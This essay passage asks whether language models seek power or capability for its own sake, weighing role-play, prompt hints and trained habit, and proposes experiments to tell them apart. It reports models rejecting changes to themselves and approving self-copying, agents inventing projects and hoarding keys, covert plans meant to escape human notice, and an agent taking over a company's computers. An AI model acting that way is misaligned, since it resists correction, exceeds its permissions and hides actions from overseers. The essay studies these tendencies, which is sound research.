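A language model that asks for more power might be role-playing. Models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that want to grow, so a model might ask for power because an AI in a story would. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that a model's picture of itself affects its choices. When researchers trained models on new descriptions of what they were, some models became more likely to reject changes to themselves and to approve of copying themselves. Even a description that mentioned no goals could have this effect. However, the models were only choosing between hypothetical options, so we don't know whether they would act the same way with real tools.

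Another explanation is that the prompt suggests the behaviour. In one InstrumentalEval task, an AI is organizing a climate conference that some sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks for its plans, including any steps "that humans may not immediately notice", and whether it would consider subtle approaches. A model that describes a secret plan may just be answering the question. Alparslan and colleagues found that harmful wording and other features of the prompts explained only about 15 percent of the variation in scores. Wording alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the rise and fall during training, but this finding doesn't show how the model would behave without hints.

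*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes a more direct test, which adds a short ending to each prompt. The ending either encourages the model to preserve its ability to act or tells it to be open and accept being overruled. The difference in the rate of instrumental answers between the two endings measures how much the model's answers depend on the ending. If a few words can make a tendency appear or disappear, it is more likely to come from the instructions than from a stable goal.

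The third explanation is habit. Training often rewards models for finishing tasks, which might explain why all six of Szeider's agents built on GPT-5 and o3 invented projects when they had nothing to do. A model whose training rewarded it for gathering information or using more computing power might keep doing so when it no longer helps, like the agent that collected more keys than it could use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has urged AI companies to investigate what "motives" lead agents to misbehave and how training produced them.

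We can try to separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If the behaviour comes from role-play, it should change when the model plays a different character. If it comes from hints, it should become rare under neutral instructions. A habit should persist through both changes but weaken if we retrain the model on many cases where the extra information or computing power is useless. If the behaviour persisted after all three changes, it would be hard to distinguish from a final goal. An agent that takes over a company's computers is a problem whichever explanation is correct.

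### Would a model pay for a useless upgrade?

There is no good direct evidence that any AI system wants capability for its own sake. None of these experiments offered a model an upgrade that it knew would be useless, so none measured the equivalent of the planner's w. A curiosity reward would not settle the matter either, because a system may not come to want what its designers rewarded.

Wang and colleagues ran another experiment that researchers could adapt. They let models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, and then had them do the one they chose. When the work was tedious, such as converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, models tended to choose the shorter version, especially the more capable ones. Researchers could therefore test whether a model would convert 80 extra temperatures in exchange for a larger memory that it would never get to use.

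A model that refused would behave like a planner with w at or near zero. One that accepted might want a larger memory for its own sake, but it might also doubt that the memory was useless, or have learned from its training that agreeing to extra work is helpful. To check, researchers could offer an equally useless reward unrelated to capability, such as a new name for one of its files. If the model did 80 extra conversions for the memory but none for the file name, that would be some evidence that it wanted to become more capable as an end.
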